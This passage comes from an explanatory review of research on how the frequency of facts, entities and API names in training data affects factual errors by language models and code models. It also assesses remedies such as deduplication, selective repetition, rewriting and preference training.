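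McKenna and colleagues replaced the verb phrase in each opening statement with a random one, so that the conclusion almost never followed. They also asked each model separately whether the conclusion was true, false or unknown. When a model labelled the conclusion true, it was about twice as likely to answer wrongly that the conclusion followed from the opening statement (1.9 times for LLaMA-65B, 2.2 for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 for PaLM-540B). The researchers call this attestation bias, because the model seems to accept a conclusion that its training data attests. They did not search the training data, however, so they showed only that a model's answer about whether a conclusion follows depends on whether it labels that conclusion true. Telling the models to ignore their memory made little difference.

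The team then swapped the names in valid inferences. "India exports tons of rice", which implies that India exports rice, became a statement about Helsinki and Granny Smith apples, or about the much less famous Sloterdijk and oatmeal cookies. The inference is equally valid whatever the names, but the models accepted fewer of the valid inferences when the names were frequent:

| Valid inferences accepted | Original names | Rare names | Frequent names |
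|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 68.4% | 63.8% | 53.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 92.3% | 66.5% | 55.3% |
| PaLM-540B | 76.2% | 58.7% | 52.4% |

All three models did better on rare names, which rarity alone would not predict. The researchers suggest that the more training text a model has seen about an entity, the harder it is for the model to make new inferences about it. But these are reasoning errors, since the models did not have to recall anything about Helsinki.

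McKenna and colleagues found a similar bias for verbs. With the names masked, the models were 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to accept a false inference if its conclusion used a more common phrase than its premise.

Newer models still have the knowledge that such shortcuts require. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) tested three models on texts about public figures that omit details such as age or country of residence. The models recalled gender and age almost perfectly, and they reliably treated slightly misspelled names as the famous person's. This helps if the user made a typo, but a model could also attribute a celebrity's biography to a little-known person whose name differs by one letter.

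### Facts that a model accepts in one direction

OLMo 2 13B accepted the statement that the footballer Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul Maradona, but rejected the statement that Raul has a sibling named Diego. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?*, published in March 2025, tested whether this asymmetry depends on which person appears more often in the training data.

The researchers used four relations that hold in both directions: marriage, siblings, twin towns and shared borders. They counted how often each entity's names appear in Dolma, an open 11-terabyte training dataset, because Wikidata's counts are a poor substitute. They then asked models to judge each fact in both directions, with up to 36 combinations of alternative names, and treated it as recognised if the model accepted any combination.

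For marriages recorded with the famous spouse first, OLMo 2 32B recognised:

| Mentions of the less frequent spouse | Famous spouse named first | Famous spouse named second |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | 70.9% | 45.0% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 76.8% | 58.9% |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 75.2% | 66.2% |
| Over 100,000 (both frequent) | 66.6% | 67.3% |

(The famous spouse always had at least 100,000 mentions. In the last row both did, and the columns show the recorded order and its reverse.)

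The gap was smaller for siblings (78.6% against 67.5% in the rarest group), and for shared borders it was not significant in that group. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B also recognised more marriages when the famous spouse came first, but they recognised slightly more borders with the rarest places when the rarer place came first.

The rarity of the two entities cannot explain these gaps, because both versions of a fact contain the same two names, but the rarity of the wording might. The researchers suggest that writers usually make the famous person the subject of a sentence, so "Diego Maradona has a brother, Raul" appears in the training data more often than the reverse. In that case, having fewer examples of one direction would explain the gaps without any competition from a wrong answer.

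The test also used only true statements, so a model that tends to say "yes" to any sentence beginning with a famous name would produce the same gap without knowing anything more about the marriage. Including an equal number of false statements about who married whom would have revealed this tendency.

### Guessing the larger country

Frequency can also serve as a shortcut. Chan and colleagues, in November 2026, studied questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. The training data of OLMo 2 mentions France about 212 million times and Brazil 67 million times, though Brazil has about 15 times the area. Across 215 countries and territories, the logarithm of mentions and the logarithm of area have a correlation of 0.62. If both follow a bell curve, choosing the more frequently mentioned country would be right for about 71% of random pairs:

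1/2 + arcsin(0.62) / π ≈ 0.71

A model that hasn't learned any areas can therefore do much better than chance by counting mentions.

Chan and colleagues trained models with 163 million parameters on natural text mixed with different amounts of correct comparisons of countries' areas. At regular intervals, they tested whether the countries' frequencies, their order in the question or their true areas best predicted the model's choices. Frequency was the best predictor at first, but its influence peaked after 200 training steps and faded by step 1,000. The models then tended to choose by position, favoring either the first country or the last. They learned to compare areas only if correct comparisons made up at least 0.1% of the training data, and with 1% they skipped the stage of choosing by position.

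When the team selected natural text that mentioned every country about equally often, the frequency stage became much weaker. When the added comparisons were also evenly distributed, the stage almost disappeared and the models learned the correct method soonest. This is good evidence that uneven frequencies cause the shortcut, although selecting text this way also changes the subject matter. With the usual uneven frequencies, a bias towards the more frequent country remained late in training.

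The same stages appeared in OLMo 2 32B across nine kinds of comparison, each asked as "which is larger" and "which is smaller" or the equivalent. In the earliest saved version, frequency best predicted the model's answers in 15 of the 18 cases, including eight of the nine "smaller" questions. The more frequent entity is usually the wrong answer to those questions, so partial knowledge of the right answers does not fully explain the early model's choices. The researchers could not change the training data of a model this large, so their causal evidence comes only from the small models.

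A trained model can get these comparisons wrong even when it has the facts. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked ten models with 1 to 32 billion parameters to compare entities such as rivers, mountains and cities, and asked separately for the figures, such as the length of each river. The models would have made substantially fewer errors if they had followed their own figures. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B gave more accurate figures than some much larger models, but did worse on the comparisons.

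To isolate the effect of popularity, the team built a set of questions in which the more popular entity was the right answer exactly half the time. They balanced the order of the names, word associations and the accuracy of the model's own figures in the same way. The models were 1.1 to 1.25 times as likely to be right when the popular entity was the right answer. A ratio of 1.2 would mean, for example, that a model got 60% of those questions right and 50% of the others. The order of the names affected accuracy more than popularity did in every model, and nearly doubled it in the model most affected.

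Lehmann and colleagues found that larger models relied on their own figures mainly when those figures were accurate, while the smallest models' reliance did not depend on accuracy. This is hard to reconcile with Zhang and colleagues' finding that overshadowing increases with model size. Natural questions are probably the better guide to how chatbots behave. Letting the Qwen3 models reason before answering raised their accuracy by 5 to 9 points, but they still sometimes contradicted their own figures.

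### Wrong answers from models that know the facts

Similar errors occur with people. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (July 2026), Hu, Tong and colleagues wrote 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives a description that broadly fits both scientists, then adds a fact that rules one out. For example, the researchers might ask whether Albert Einstein or Edward Witten is the theoretical physicist who never won the Nobel Prize in Physics. They also asked separately whether each man had won it.

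| Model | Wrong, all questions | Wrong, when it answered both separate questions correctly | Wrong, when given both profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, without reasoning | 37.2% | 34.5% | 3.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low effort | 23.9% | 19.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.2, low effort | 11.8% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high effort | 6.2% | 2.6% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low effort | 2.5% | 2.0% | 0% |

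The models could follow the question when the profiles gave them the facts. Their errors without the profiles show that a model can answer two simple questions correctly and still fail to combine the answers. However, the simple questions were yes-or-no, so a model may have guessed some of the answers correctly without knowing the facts.

Hu and colleagues attribute the errors to frequency. In their mathematical model, the odds of the wrong answer depend on how often the association behind it appeared in the training data, relative to the association behind the right answer. But their main theorem assumes that the details in the question do not change those odds, which is close to assuming that the language model ignores the deciding fact. They did not measure frequencies in training data.

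Some of the same researchers tested the role of frequency in September. In *When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a model was asked whether Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart recorded for Warner Bros. but did not play with the All-Stars. Both men recorded for Warner Bros., but Clapton played with the All-Stars, so the answer is Stewart. The model chose Clapton. The researchers suggest that it associated Warner Bros. more strongly with Clapton than with Stewart.

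They then trained three existing models further on facts about 50 pairs of invented people. The two people in each pair shared four facts and differed in a fifth. The team varied how unequally the shared facts appeared for each person, and measured how far this shifted the model's preference between the two names, as a difference in average log-probability per token:

| Model | Equal exposure | Most unequal exposure |
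|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.028 | 0.232 |
| Llama-3.2 | 0.002 | 0.064 |
| Ministral-3 | 0.013 | 0.564 |

A value of 0.564 means the relative probability per token changed by a factor of about 1.8, while 0.064 means a change of only about 7%. Unequal exposure therefore shifts a model's preference, but by very different amounts. The measure does not show how many answers changed from right to wrong.

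### Rarity or competition?

Competition from more frequent entities explains some errors that rarity cannot, because the model has learned the relevant facts. For example, a model may give the right lengths for two rivers and then pick the shorter one when asked which is longer. Many of the errors about scientists also involve facts the model has learned. Calderon and colleagues found that Gemini-3-Pro had stored most of the rare facts it failed to recall. Competition from more frequent facts could be one reason for such failures, but they did not test for this.

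Other errors have no obvious link to a more frequent entity. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday. If a more frequent person's birthday had been overshadowing his, the model should have tended to repeat that date. One would expect scattered guesses from a model that had learned no date for him.

Hu and colleagues found that models made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous scientist, in all eight of their model settings. GPT-5.2 at high effort was wrong on 8.2% of these questions and 13.5% of the others. They measured fame by the views, length and external links of each scientist's Wikipedia page. This comparison is a more direct test of whether frequent entities simply crowd out rarer ones, which should cause more errors when the wrong candidate is more famous.

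Rarity is a plausible explanation, because a model is more likely to know that Einstein won a Nobel Prize than that an obscure physicist did, and so can rule Einstein out more easily. When GPT-5.2 at high effort got only one of the two separate facts right, it answered the question wrong 46% of the time if it had missed the fact that ruled out the wrong scientist, and 32% of the time if it had missed the one about the right scientist. Hu and colleagues conclude that particular associations, rather than fame in general, compete with each other, such as the association between a person and an award or university.

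Tong and colleagues estimated how common each kind of error is. They checked separately whether a model knew the relevant facts, asked each question repeatedly, and sorted the errors by the pattern of answers:

| Share of errors | Questions about scientists | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacked the knowledge | 43% | 37% |
| The model had learned something wrong | 5% | 48% |
| The model knew the fact, but another association won | 35% | 11% |
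| The answers were unstable | 15% | 2% |

Competition was much more common in the scientist questions, which the researchers designed to provoke it, than in ordinary trivia. The percentages are rough because the sorting rules differed between the tests. The 11% may also be too low, because if a model always gives Oslo as Tollan's birthplace, this method would classify the error as wrong knowledge, even if the model learned it from thousands of true sentences about other poets.

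## Can deliberate repetition reduce false statements?

If a model gets Mira Tollan's birthplace wrong because the fact is too rare, or because other poets' birthplaces are too common, its developers could change how often the fact appears in the training data. Upweighting means making chosen training examples count more, usually by repeating them. Miao and Kearns (full results in *PNAS*, February 2026) tested whether upweighting reduces false statements and concluded that deduplication is not always beneficial.

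### Film facts in a bigram model

The simplest experiments used bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. A training statement might be "Timothée Chalamet, Zendaya, Dune: Part Two, Denis Villeneuve, Science Fiction, 2024". The model counts how often each item follows another and converts the counts into probabilities. It can therefore combine true statements into a false one. After "Science Fiction", it chooses a year without using the title, so it may add the year of a different science fiction film.

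Miao and Kearns varied how unevenly the films were represented in the training data. As the monofact rate rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false statements in the output rose from about 0 to 50%. They had expected a rise because of Kalai and Vempala's theorem, but the theorem may not fully explain it. The training sets were all the same size, so those with a low monofact rate generally contained fewer different films, which gave the model fewer to mix up.

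An earlier version of the study also tested Google's Gemini, with more than 1,000 invented statements in the prompt. Gemini produced more false statements when more of the facts appeared only once, provided that a few facts were far more frequent than the rest. When the frequencies followed a bell curve, the monofact rate stayed between 70% and 90%, and Miao and Kearns found no relationship between that rate and false statements. They did not test upweighting on Gemini.

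The upweighting test used the original training set, so the monofact rate stayed the same, but counted some of the bigram model's training statements more than once. In the earlier version, this cut false statements by up to half, with the largest reductions where the monofact rate was high. Counting 312 of the 5,000 statements twice raised miscalibration sharply. Counting all 5,000 twice had no effect, because doubling every count leaves the probabilities unchanged.

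### Fewer false statements or fewer subjects?

A model can make fewer false statements simply by talking more about what it knows best. Suppose a bigram model trains on ten science fiction films from ten different years, with no people in common. It always matches the cast, title and director correctly, but after "Science Fiction" it picks one of the ten years at random. Now suppose that one film's statement counts ten times, so that it supplies 10 of the 19 training examples:

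| | Before repetition | After repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Output about the repeated film | 10% | 53% |
| False statements when writing freely | 90% | 70% |
| Correct years when asked once about each film | 10% | 10% |

Repeating one film in the training data lowers the rate of false statements by 20 percentage points, but the model does no better on a quiz. It answers with the repeated film's year more often, which makes it more accurate about that film but less accurate about the other nine. When it generates text freely, the gain outweighs the loss because it now writes about the repeated film more than half the time.

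The main text of the *PNAS* paper reports no measure of output variety, so less varied output could explain at least part of the improvement. Miao and Kearns warn that a model might favour the repeated facts when it writes freely. They compare this to "Golden Gate Claude", a version of Claude that kept mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge after researchers strengthened one of its internal features. They advise developers to check carefully which examples they repeat.

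Ramesh and colleagues ran the bigram experiment again with invented statements that each linked a person, a food and a place. Of 25,000 possible statements, 2,000 were true, and the model trained on a sample of 200. Repeating some of the training facts ten times reduced false statements only modestly, and repeating more facts did not always reduce them further.

The same researchers also added random noise to the model's counts, as differentially private training might. Noise makes a model miscalibrated, as repetition does, but the more noise they added, the more false statements the model produced. This is consistent with the theorem, which gives only a minimum error rate. Miscalibration lowers that minimum, but the actual error rate depends on which statements gain probability. Repetition shifts probability towards statements from the training data, while noise shifts some of it towards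 combinations that never occurred there.

### Opposite results in T5 and GPT-2

The 40% reduction that Miao and Kearns emphasise comes from T5-Small, a model with about 60 million parameters, which they fine-tuned on synthetic biographical facts. They repeated 5% of the examples ten times late in training. They report that the model's accuracy did not fall.

Five percent sounds like a small intervention, but the repeats add up. If the chosen examples appear ten times and the others once, they make up about a third of what the model processes at that stage:

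0.05 × 10 / (0.05 × 10 + 0.95) ≈ 34%

The method worked much less well in two GPT-2 models. Repeating examples early in training reduced false statements by only 8% to 10%, repeating them late increased false statements, and doing both had no effect. The paper nevertheless recommends repeating examples in the final stage of fine-tuning, which is when repetition increased false statements in GPT-2.

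GPT-2 is closer in design to today's chatbots than T5 is. Like them, it uses a single network to predict each token from the ones before it, while T5 has separate parts for reading the input and writing the output. All these models are tiny by current standards, so the GPT-2 results do not show that late repetition would fail in a large chatbot, but they are a good reason not to assume that the T5 result would carry over to one.

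Miao and Kearns chose the repeated examples at random, although their conclusion describes them as a "targeted subset". Choosing the examples deliberately might work better, but Miao and Kearns leave that comparison to future work. They also leave open whether repetition would harm tasks that depend on rules, such as adding 17 and 38 or counting the Rs in "BLUEBERRY".

### Does the theorem argue against deduplication?

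Since the theorem links false statements to facts that appear once, it may seem that copying those facts would help. A ten-line collection about invented poets shows why this doesn't follow:

| Line | Text | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mira Tollan was born in Askevik. | Obituary |
| 2 | The poet Mira Tollan came from Askevik. | Local history |
| 3 | Jon Brekk was born in Bergen. | Newspaper |
| 4 | Ada Venn was born in Molde. | Book review |
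| 5 | Per Holm was born in Bodø. | Interview |
| 6 | Liv Strand was born in Oslo. | School website |
| 7 | Jon Brekk was born in Bergen. | Copy of line 3 |
| 8 | Ada Venn was born in Molde. | Copy of line 4 |
| 9 | Per Holm was born in Bodø. | Copy of line 5 |
| 10 | Liv Strand was born in Oslo. | Copy of line 6 |

In the six original lines, four facts appear exactly once, so the monofact rate is 4/6, or 67%. In all ten lines, no fact appears exactly once, so the rate is zero. But just as many poets are missing as before, as with the copied birthday pages.

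Now suppose that four writers who knew nothing of the earlier texts wrote lines 7 to 10 and happened to choose the same four poets. The monofact rate would again be zero, but it would now be evidence that few poets are missing, because this case, unlike the first, satisfies the theorem's assumption that the training examples are independent samples. Ten lines would still be too few for a reliable estimate.

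More data may not solve the problem. *Just Wing It* (2024) studies sequences in which each item tends to repeat the previous one, and shows that the Good–Turing estimate can stay wrong however long the sequence gets. Web copies break the independence assumption in a similar way, although they are not arranged in such a sequence.

Better memory also does not remove the errors that the theorem predicts. The supplement to the *Nature* version of Kalai and colleagues' paper describes a calibrated model that remembers every answer in its training data, guesses at the others, and abstains at the rate found in that data. With enough examples and many possible wrong answers per question, its error rate is close to the singleton rate. Because this model already remembers the known answers, repeating them could reduce errors only by making it favour known subjects over unknown ones, which would make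 it miscalibrated.

Miao and Kearns's experiments are consistent with this, because they treat the added copies as a source of miscalibration, not as a way to lower the monofact rate. Their results therefore support deliberately repeating some examples, but not keeping whatever copies a web crawl contains.

### Repeating what the web has already repeated

Some developers now remove duplicates and then repeat selected documents. *K2-V2* (2025) describes a 70-billion-parameter model trained largely on TxT360, a collection whose web portion comes from 99 crawls. Its developers deduplicated across all the crawls at once, then repeated documents three, five, eight or ten times depending on how many duplicates each had. They write that deduplication makes repetition "a design choice, not an accident". Under this rule, 500 copies of the notice about Tollan would be reduced to at most ten.

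A high duplicate count does not always mean that a document is worth repeating. *LLM360 K2* points out that it may reflect reposts of a good article, but also page templates or repeated crawls of the same page. In OSCAR, another web collection, *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) found 1.8 million documents with the same notice telling visitors to register before logging in. Developers therefore combine the count with other signs of quality:

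- *FineWeb2* sets its weights according to how often its quality filters rejected documents from duplicate groups of each size.
- *xGen-small Technical Report* (2025) uses the count as one quality signal among many. It warns that leftover near-duplicates otherwise change the mixture without anyone having decided on it.
- *K2-V2* also recommends looking at how many years a document has stayed on the web.

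The published results provide little evidence about factual accuracy. The TxT360 project's raw results, which hunterhector posted in *fix data columns*, include scores on HellaSwag. This test measures how well a model chooses a sensible ending for a passage, not how many facts it recalls. After 130,000 training steps, a model scored 70.3% with deduplicated text and 72.6% with repeated documents added. A model trained on FineWeb, which is deduplicated only within each crawl, scored 75.7%.

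It is also unclear whether the models in that comparison saw many documents more than once. In *Upsampling experiment details*, egor-pakhomov asked how the team had built its 1.5-trillion-token sample. A project member believed, but did not confirm, that the team had drawn it from the enlarged collection, which by egor-pakhomov's figures had grown from 5 to 15 trillion tokens. A random tenth of that collection would include, on average, about one copy of a document repeated ten times and 0.1 copies of a document that appeared once. If the sample was drawn this way, the comparison mainly tested which documents a model should see, not whether seeing them repeatedly helps.

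Sampling by duplicate count also favours facts that are already widespread. It would give more weight to a syndicated notice about Tollan than to a profile of another poet that appeared in a single local newspaper, which could widen the gap in recall between the two poets. Wang and colleagues' experiment at Tencent is still better evidence of measured effects on factual questions, since its models did better on both factual tests when the filter kept a few copies of moderately repeated passages instead of one.

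### Rewriting a fact instead of copying it

Developers can also have a language model reword a document, which repeats its facts without duplicating the text. The strongest evidence that this helps comes from synthetic data, where Allen-Zhu and Li's models correctly answered far more questions about people whose biographies appeared in several wordings and sentence orders. Deduplication filters would normally keep such rewrites.

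*K2-V2* applies a version of this on a large scale. Its developers used a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to turn TxT360 documents into about 950 billion words of question-and-answer pairs, compared with 3.5 trillion words of deduplicated English web text. They recommend basing synthetic text on existing documents. The model trained on these pairs together with all its other data, so its scores can't show how much the pairs contributed to its factual recall.

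Question-and-answer pairs might be especially useful for a fact like Tollan's birthplace, because they match the way a user would ask for it. But rewriting, unlike copying, can add false statements to the training data, for example if the rewriting model changes Askevik to Oslo. Such mistakes are most likely when the model departs from the source and fills in details from memory. A developer would need to check the names and dates in each rewrite against the original.

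Rewrites improve on exact copies only in how a model learns a fact. They add no independent evidence that the fact is true. Ten rewordings of a mistaken obituary repeat the same mistake, and they lower the monofact rate just as misleadingly as ten copies would.

### Making the popular wrong answer less likely

Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PretrainRL*, combine repetition with a method aimed at competition from frequent facts. To find the popular answers that might crowd out rarer ones, they asked a model many questions of each kind and collected the 20 answers it gave most often. For each training question, they chose five wrong answers from this pool and paired each with the right one. They then trained the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one. Its loss for one pair is:

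loss = −log σ(β × [log(p_new(true) / p_old(true)) − log(p_new(false) / p_old(false))])

Here p_old is the probability before this training, p_new is the current probability, σ is the sigmoid, and β controls the strength of the effect. The loss falls as the difference in brackets grows.

That difference can grow without the model becoming more likely to give the right answer. Suppose a model gives Askevik a probability of 1% and Oslo 40%. Raising Askevik to 10% makes the difference log 10, or about 2.3. Lowering Oslo to 4% instead gives the same value, but the 36 points taken from Oslo may go to another wrong answer, such as Bergen. Liu and colleagues therefore added ordinary next-token training on the true answers.

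They tested the method on PopQA, the set of questions about entities of varying popularity that Mallen and colleagues built:

| Accuracy on PopQA | Before | DPO only | Next-token training only | Both (PretrainRL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13.1% | 9.7% | 30.0% | 37.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.3% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 48.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.7% | 15.7% | 13.4% | 50.2% |

For the two Qwen models, more exposure to the facts produced most of the gain, and adding DPO raised accuracy by another 8 to 10 points, which supports the view that some errors come from competition as well as rarity. Llama's result is harder to interpret because ordinary training on the facts cut its accuracy on PopQA by 10 points but nearly doubled it on a test built from Wikidata. Opposite effects on two similar tests suggest a problem with the training settings, so PretrainRL's large advantage in that row may be exaggerated.

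The gains are also probably limited to the facts in the training set. Liu and colleagues trained the models on PopQA, repeated three times, and do not mention setting any questions aside for testing. If the models had already seen the answers, the scores show how well PretrainRL teaches chosen facts, not whether a model trained this way would make fewer false statements about other poets or films. Even after training, Qwen3-4B answered only 38% of the questions correctly.

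The method lowered Qwen3-4B's score from 71.8% to 66.1% on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and from 83.6% to 81.0% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model's score barely changed on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and rose on a harder mathematics test. The researchers describe this as no noticeable overall decline, which seems generous given the drop of nearly six points on BBH, though ordinary fine-tuning did far more damage.

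Liu and colleagues also argue that teaching a model to say "I don't know" only conceals its errors. That may be fair when the model has stored the answer but fails to retrieve it. But repetition cannot cover every obscure person a user might ask about, and when a person is missing from the training data, the model can reliably avoid a false statement only by abstaining.

### Documents or facts?

Deduplication removes repeated documents and passages, while selective repetition increases how often chosen facts appear in the training data, so a developer can often do both. For Tollan, a developer could delete 499 of the 500 reprints and add nine accurate rewrites of the remaining notice. The model would then have ten exposures to her birthplace but be much less likely to memorise the exact wording. Lee and colleagues' finding that models trained on deduplicated data copy less text is not evidence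 against adding those rewrites.

The two approaches do conflict when copies are the only way a model gets enough exposures. Few developers will rewrite every obscure fact, so a filter that keeps one copy of each document may leave some facts too rare to learn. Keeping ten copies of the notice might prevent that, but it would also make the model more likely to reproduce it verbatim. If the notice contained Tollan's home address, the model could learn the address from the copies along with her birthplace, whereas a rewrite could leave the address out.

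Repetition also uses training time that could have gone to other text, and how much this matters depends on what users will ask. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) notes that developers generally prefer to remove duplicates for wider coverage when they do not know what a model will be used for. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, knew the questions in advance. A company whose assistant answers questions about its own 200 products is in a similar position and could reasonably repeat those facts many times. The developer of a general chatbot has much less reason to repeat facts about Tollan rather than about the thousands of other poets who appear only once.

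## Do code models make more errors with rare APIs and packages?

Programs depend on exact names, and many of those names are obscure. Most software calls functions from libraries, which are collections of ready-made code. The functions a library offers to other programs form its API (application programming interface). Developers publish libraries as packages in public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript.

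In code, a function or package corresponds to an entity. The facts about it include its exact name, its location in the library, the arguments it accepts and the versions that include it. For example, Amazon's Python library for its cloud services has a function called `add_user_to_group`. A model that wrote `put_user_in_group` instead would be making a factual error, even though a programmer would understand the intended meaning.

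Software can detect many of these errors automatically. Python raises a different type of error for a missing module, a nonexistent function and a call with the wrong arguments. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (2026) defines library hallucinations by these kinds of errors and excludes syntax errors, which it compares to bad grammar.

Automatic checks can miss errors, because a valid call can still do the wrong thing and a registered package name may not be the right one. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) tested coding models that run on a user's own computer. Half of the package names its detector flagged were registered on PyPI, as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects.

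### Calls to frequent and rare functions

*On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation* (Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) introduces CloudAPIBench, a set of 622 short Python tasks that use Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services. Each task gives a model the opening lines of a program and a comment such as "Add a user to an IAM group", and the model has to write the function call that comes next.

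The team estimated how often a model had seen each function by counting definitions and calls with the same name in The Stack v2, one of the largest open collections of code for training models. They classed functions with up to 10 occurrences as rare, those with 11 to 100 as middling, and those with more than 100 as frequent.

The test checks each answer against a stub, a dummy function that has the real function's name and arguments but does nothing. A call is valid if Python can match it to the stub. It fails if it uses a wrong name, omits a required argument or includes an invented argument. The test does not check whether the values passed make sense.

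| Valid calls | Frequent functions | Middling functions | Rare functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.66% | 78.67% | 38.58% |
| DeepSeekCoder-33B | 90.24% | 70.00% | 34.83% |
| StarCoder2-15B | 88.78% | 57.33% | 24.72% |
| DeepSeekCoder-1.3B | 79.02% | 22.67% | 5.24% |

All 12 models did much worse on rare functions. General programming skill made surprisingly little difference. GPT-4o scored 90% and DeepSeekCoder-33B 52% on HumanEval, a standard test of small programming problems, but they were less than four points apart on rare functions. Model size mattered most for functions of middling frequency, where the larger DeepSeekCoder beat the smaller one by 47 points, compared with 11 points on frequent functions and 30 on rare ones. This pattern resembles the S-shaped curve, steepest in the middle, that Smith and colleagues fitted to scholarly references.

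Over half of the invalid calls to rare functions used a name that does not exist. Given a comment about getting the latest upgrade details of a "compose deployment", Google's CodeGemma-7B called `get_latest_upgrade_details` instead of the real function, `get_compose_deployment_upgrade_progress`. The model turned the comment into a plausible name, much as a model that has never learned a poet's birthplace gives a plausible town. It could not abstain because the task required a call.

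These results are from 2024, and there appear to be no published scores by frequency band for later models. Newer models probably know more of these functions, but nobody seems to have measured whether the gap in scores between frequent and rare ones has narrowed.

### Is rarity the reason?

A function may be rare because few people need it or because it is new. CloudAPIBench's rare band starts at zero occurrences and includes functions that Amazon had only recently released. If a function came out after a model's training data ended, the model could not have learned it, and its failure does not show how many examples would have been enough. Jain and colleagues do not report functions with no occurrences separately.

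Counting by name also misses context. Several Amazon services have a function called `create_cluster`, so the count for one includes uses of the others. The team counted only files that seemed to involve the right company, but did not check for the right service. These mistakes probably hide the difference between the bands more than they create it. Jain and colleagues admit that the counting is imperfect but argue that it is reliable because the results match their expectations. That is a weak defence, since they set out to study the link between frequency and errors. The counts fit StarCoder2 best because it was trained on The Stack v2, and they only approximate how often each API appeared in GPT-4o's training data.

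Rare functions might also be harder to call. The researchers tried to include equally complicated calls in each band, but another of their experiments offers better evidence. When they gave StarCoder2-3B, a small model, a short description of the right function and a list of its arguments, its valid calls across all tasks rose from 41.80% to 87.14%. The published percentages imply that 267 of the 622 tasks concerned rare functions. Even if all its calls on the other tasks were valid, at least 70% of its calls to rare functions must have been valid too, up from 11.61% without this help. Most rare functions are evidently easy to call for a model that can read how they work, just as Kandpal and colleagues found that models could answer rare trivia questions from a passage.

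*A Comprehensive Framework for Evaluating API-oriented Code Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) found the same association with a different test. For both models in the study, the functions the model got wrong were substantially less popular than those it got right. None of these studies deleted a function's uses from the training data and retrained the model, so the evidence that frequency causes the difference is weaker for code than for trivia.

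### Functions that no public code contains

*Towards Mitigating API Hallucination in Code Generated by LLMs* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared errors on public and private functions using 200 pieces of code from an internal Huawei project. Half called functions from public libraries, and half called the project's own. Four models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters made errors in 12.75% of the calls to public libraries and 85.25% of the calls to the project's functions.

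A private function should not appear in public training data, and the basic prompt did not describe it either, so a human programmer who had never seen the project would also fail. The 85% figure therefore applies to functions absent from the training data, not to rare ones, and it does not show whether a function with ten public uses is harder than one with a thousand.

Even when Chen and colleagues listed valid functions in the prompt, the models still got 44% of the project's calls wrong. In one example from a public Java project, the correct function was `willReact`, but CodeLlama-7B wrote `getReact`. Java programmers often start such names with "get", so this common pattern may have displaced the correct name, as frequent facts do in overshadowing.

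Chen and colleagues' remedy is a program that lists the functions available at the current point in the code and, as the model writes a function name, blocks any token that cannot lead to one of them. On recent Java projects, this cut the share of wrong calls by 74% compared with showing the models similar code from the same project. It prevents invented names, but the model can still choose the wrong existing function.

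More recent tests had similar results. In *Learning from Execution* (2026), models wrote programs for private libraries with all the necessary documentation in the prompt, and no model's first attempt worked more than 60% of the time. *To See is Not to Master* (2026) found that models often left out or misused functions whose specifications they had just been given. Some of these failures are ordinary programming mistakes, since a working program requires more than valid calls, but the results do show that models need to know more than a function's signature to use it reliably.

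### Invented packages

Models also invent whole packages. This creates a security risk called slopsquatting, in which an attacker publishes a malicious package under an invented name and waits for someone to install it. In *We Have a Package for You!* (2024), Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of Python and JavaScript code, then checked whether the packages the models recommended appeared in lists from PyPI and npm. On average, 5.2% of the packages recommended by commercial models and 21.7% of those recommended by open models did not exist.

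Half of the prompts concerned questions and packages that were popular in 2023, and the other half concerned earlier ones. All 16 models invented Python packages more often for the recent prompts, at a rate about 10% higher on average. One obvious explanation is that the models' training data contained little about packages that had only just become popular.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2. Their rates ranged from 3.63% to 5.02%. The difference between older and "recent" topics remained:

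| Invented names, as share of all package mentions | Popular before 2023 | Popular in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from Stack Overflow, a programmers' forum | 2.28% | 3.10% |
| Tasks written from package descriptions | 4.79% | 5.44% |

A training cutoff is unlikely to explain the remaining gap, because packages that became popular in 2023 were no longer new by 2026. There may still be less text about these packages than about long-established ones, or the topics that became popular in 2023 may be harder. The prompts had been public since January 2025, so some of the models may also have trained on them.

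Neither study properly tested the effect of package popularity. The package descriptions came from the 5,000 most downloaded packages for each language, which excludes almost all rarely used packages. Errors are also hard to relate to popularity because an invented package has no frequency. Several real packages often suit the same programming task, so it may be unclear which one the model failed to recall.

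Some invented package names recur too consistently to be random guesses. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package and ran each one ten more times. The same name reappeared in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%. Churilov found 104 names that all five newer models invented, and 54 of those names were one character away from the name of a real package.

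Churilov suggests that models learn some of these names from tutorials that call a package by an informal name or by the name of a module inside it. For example, Python programs that use the PyYAML package import it as `yaml`. If this explanation is right, such errors come from wording that is common in the training data, not from a lack of examples. The explanation is still a guess, because nobody has searched the training data for the names.

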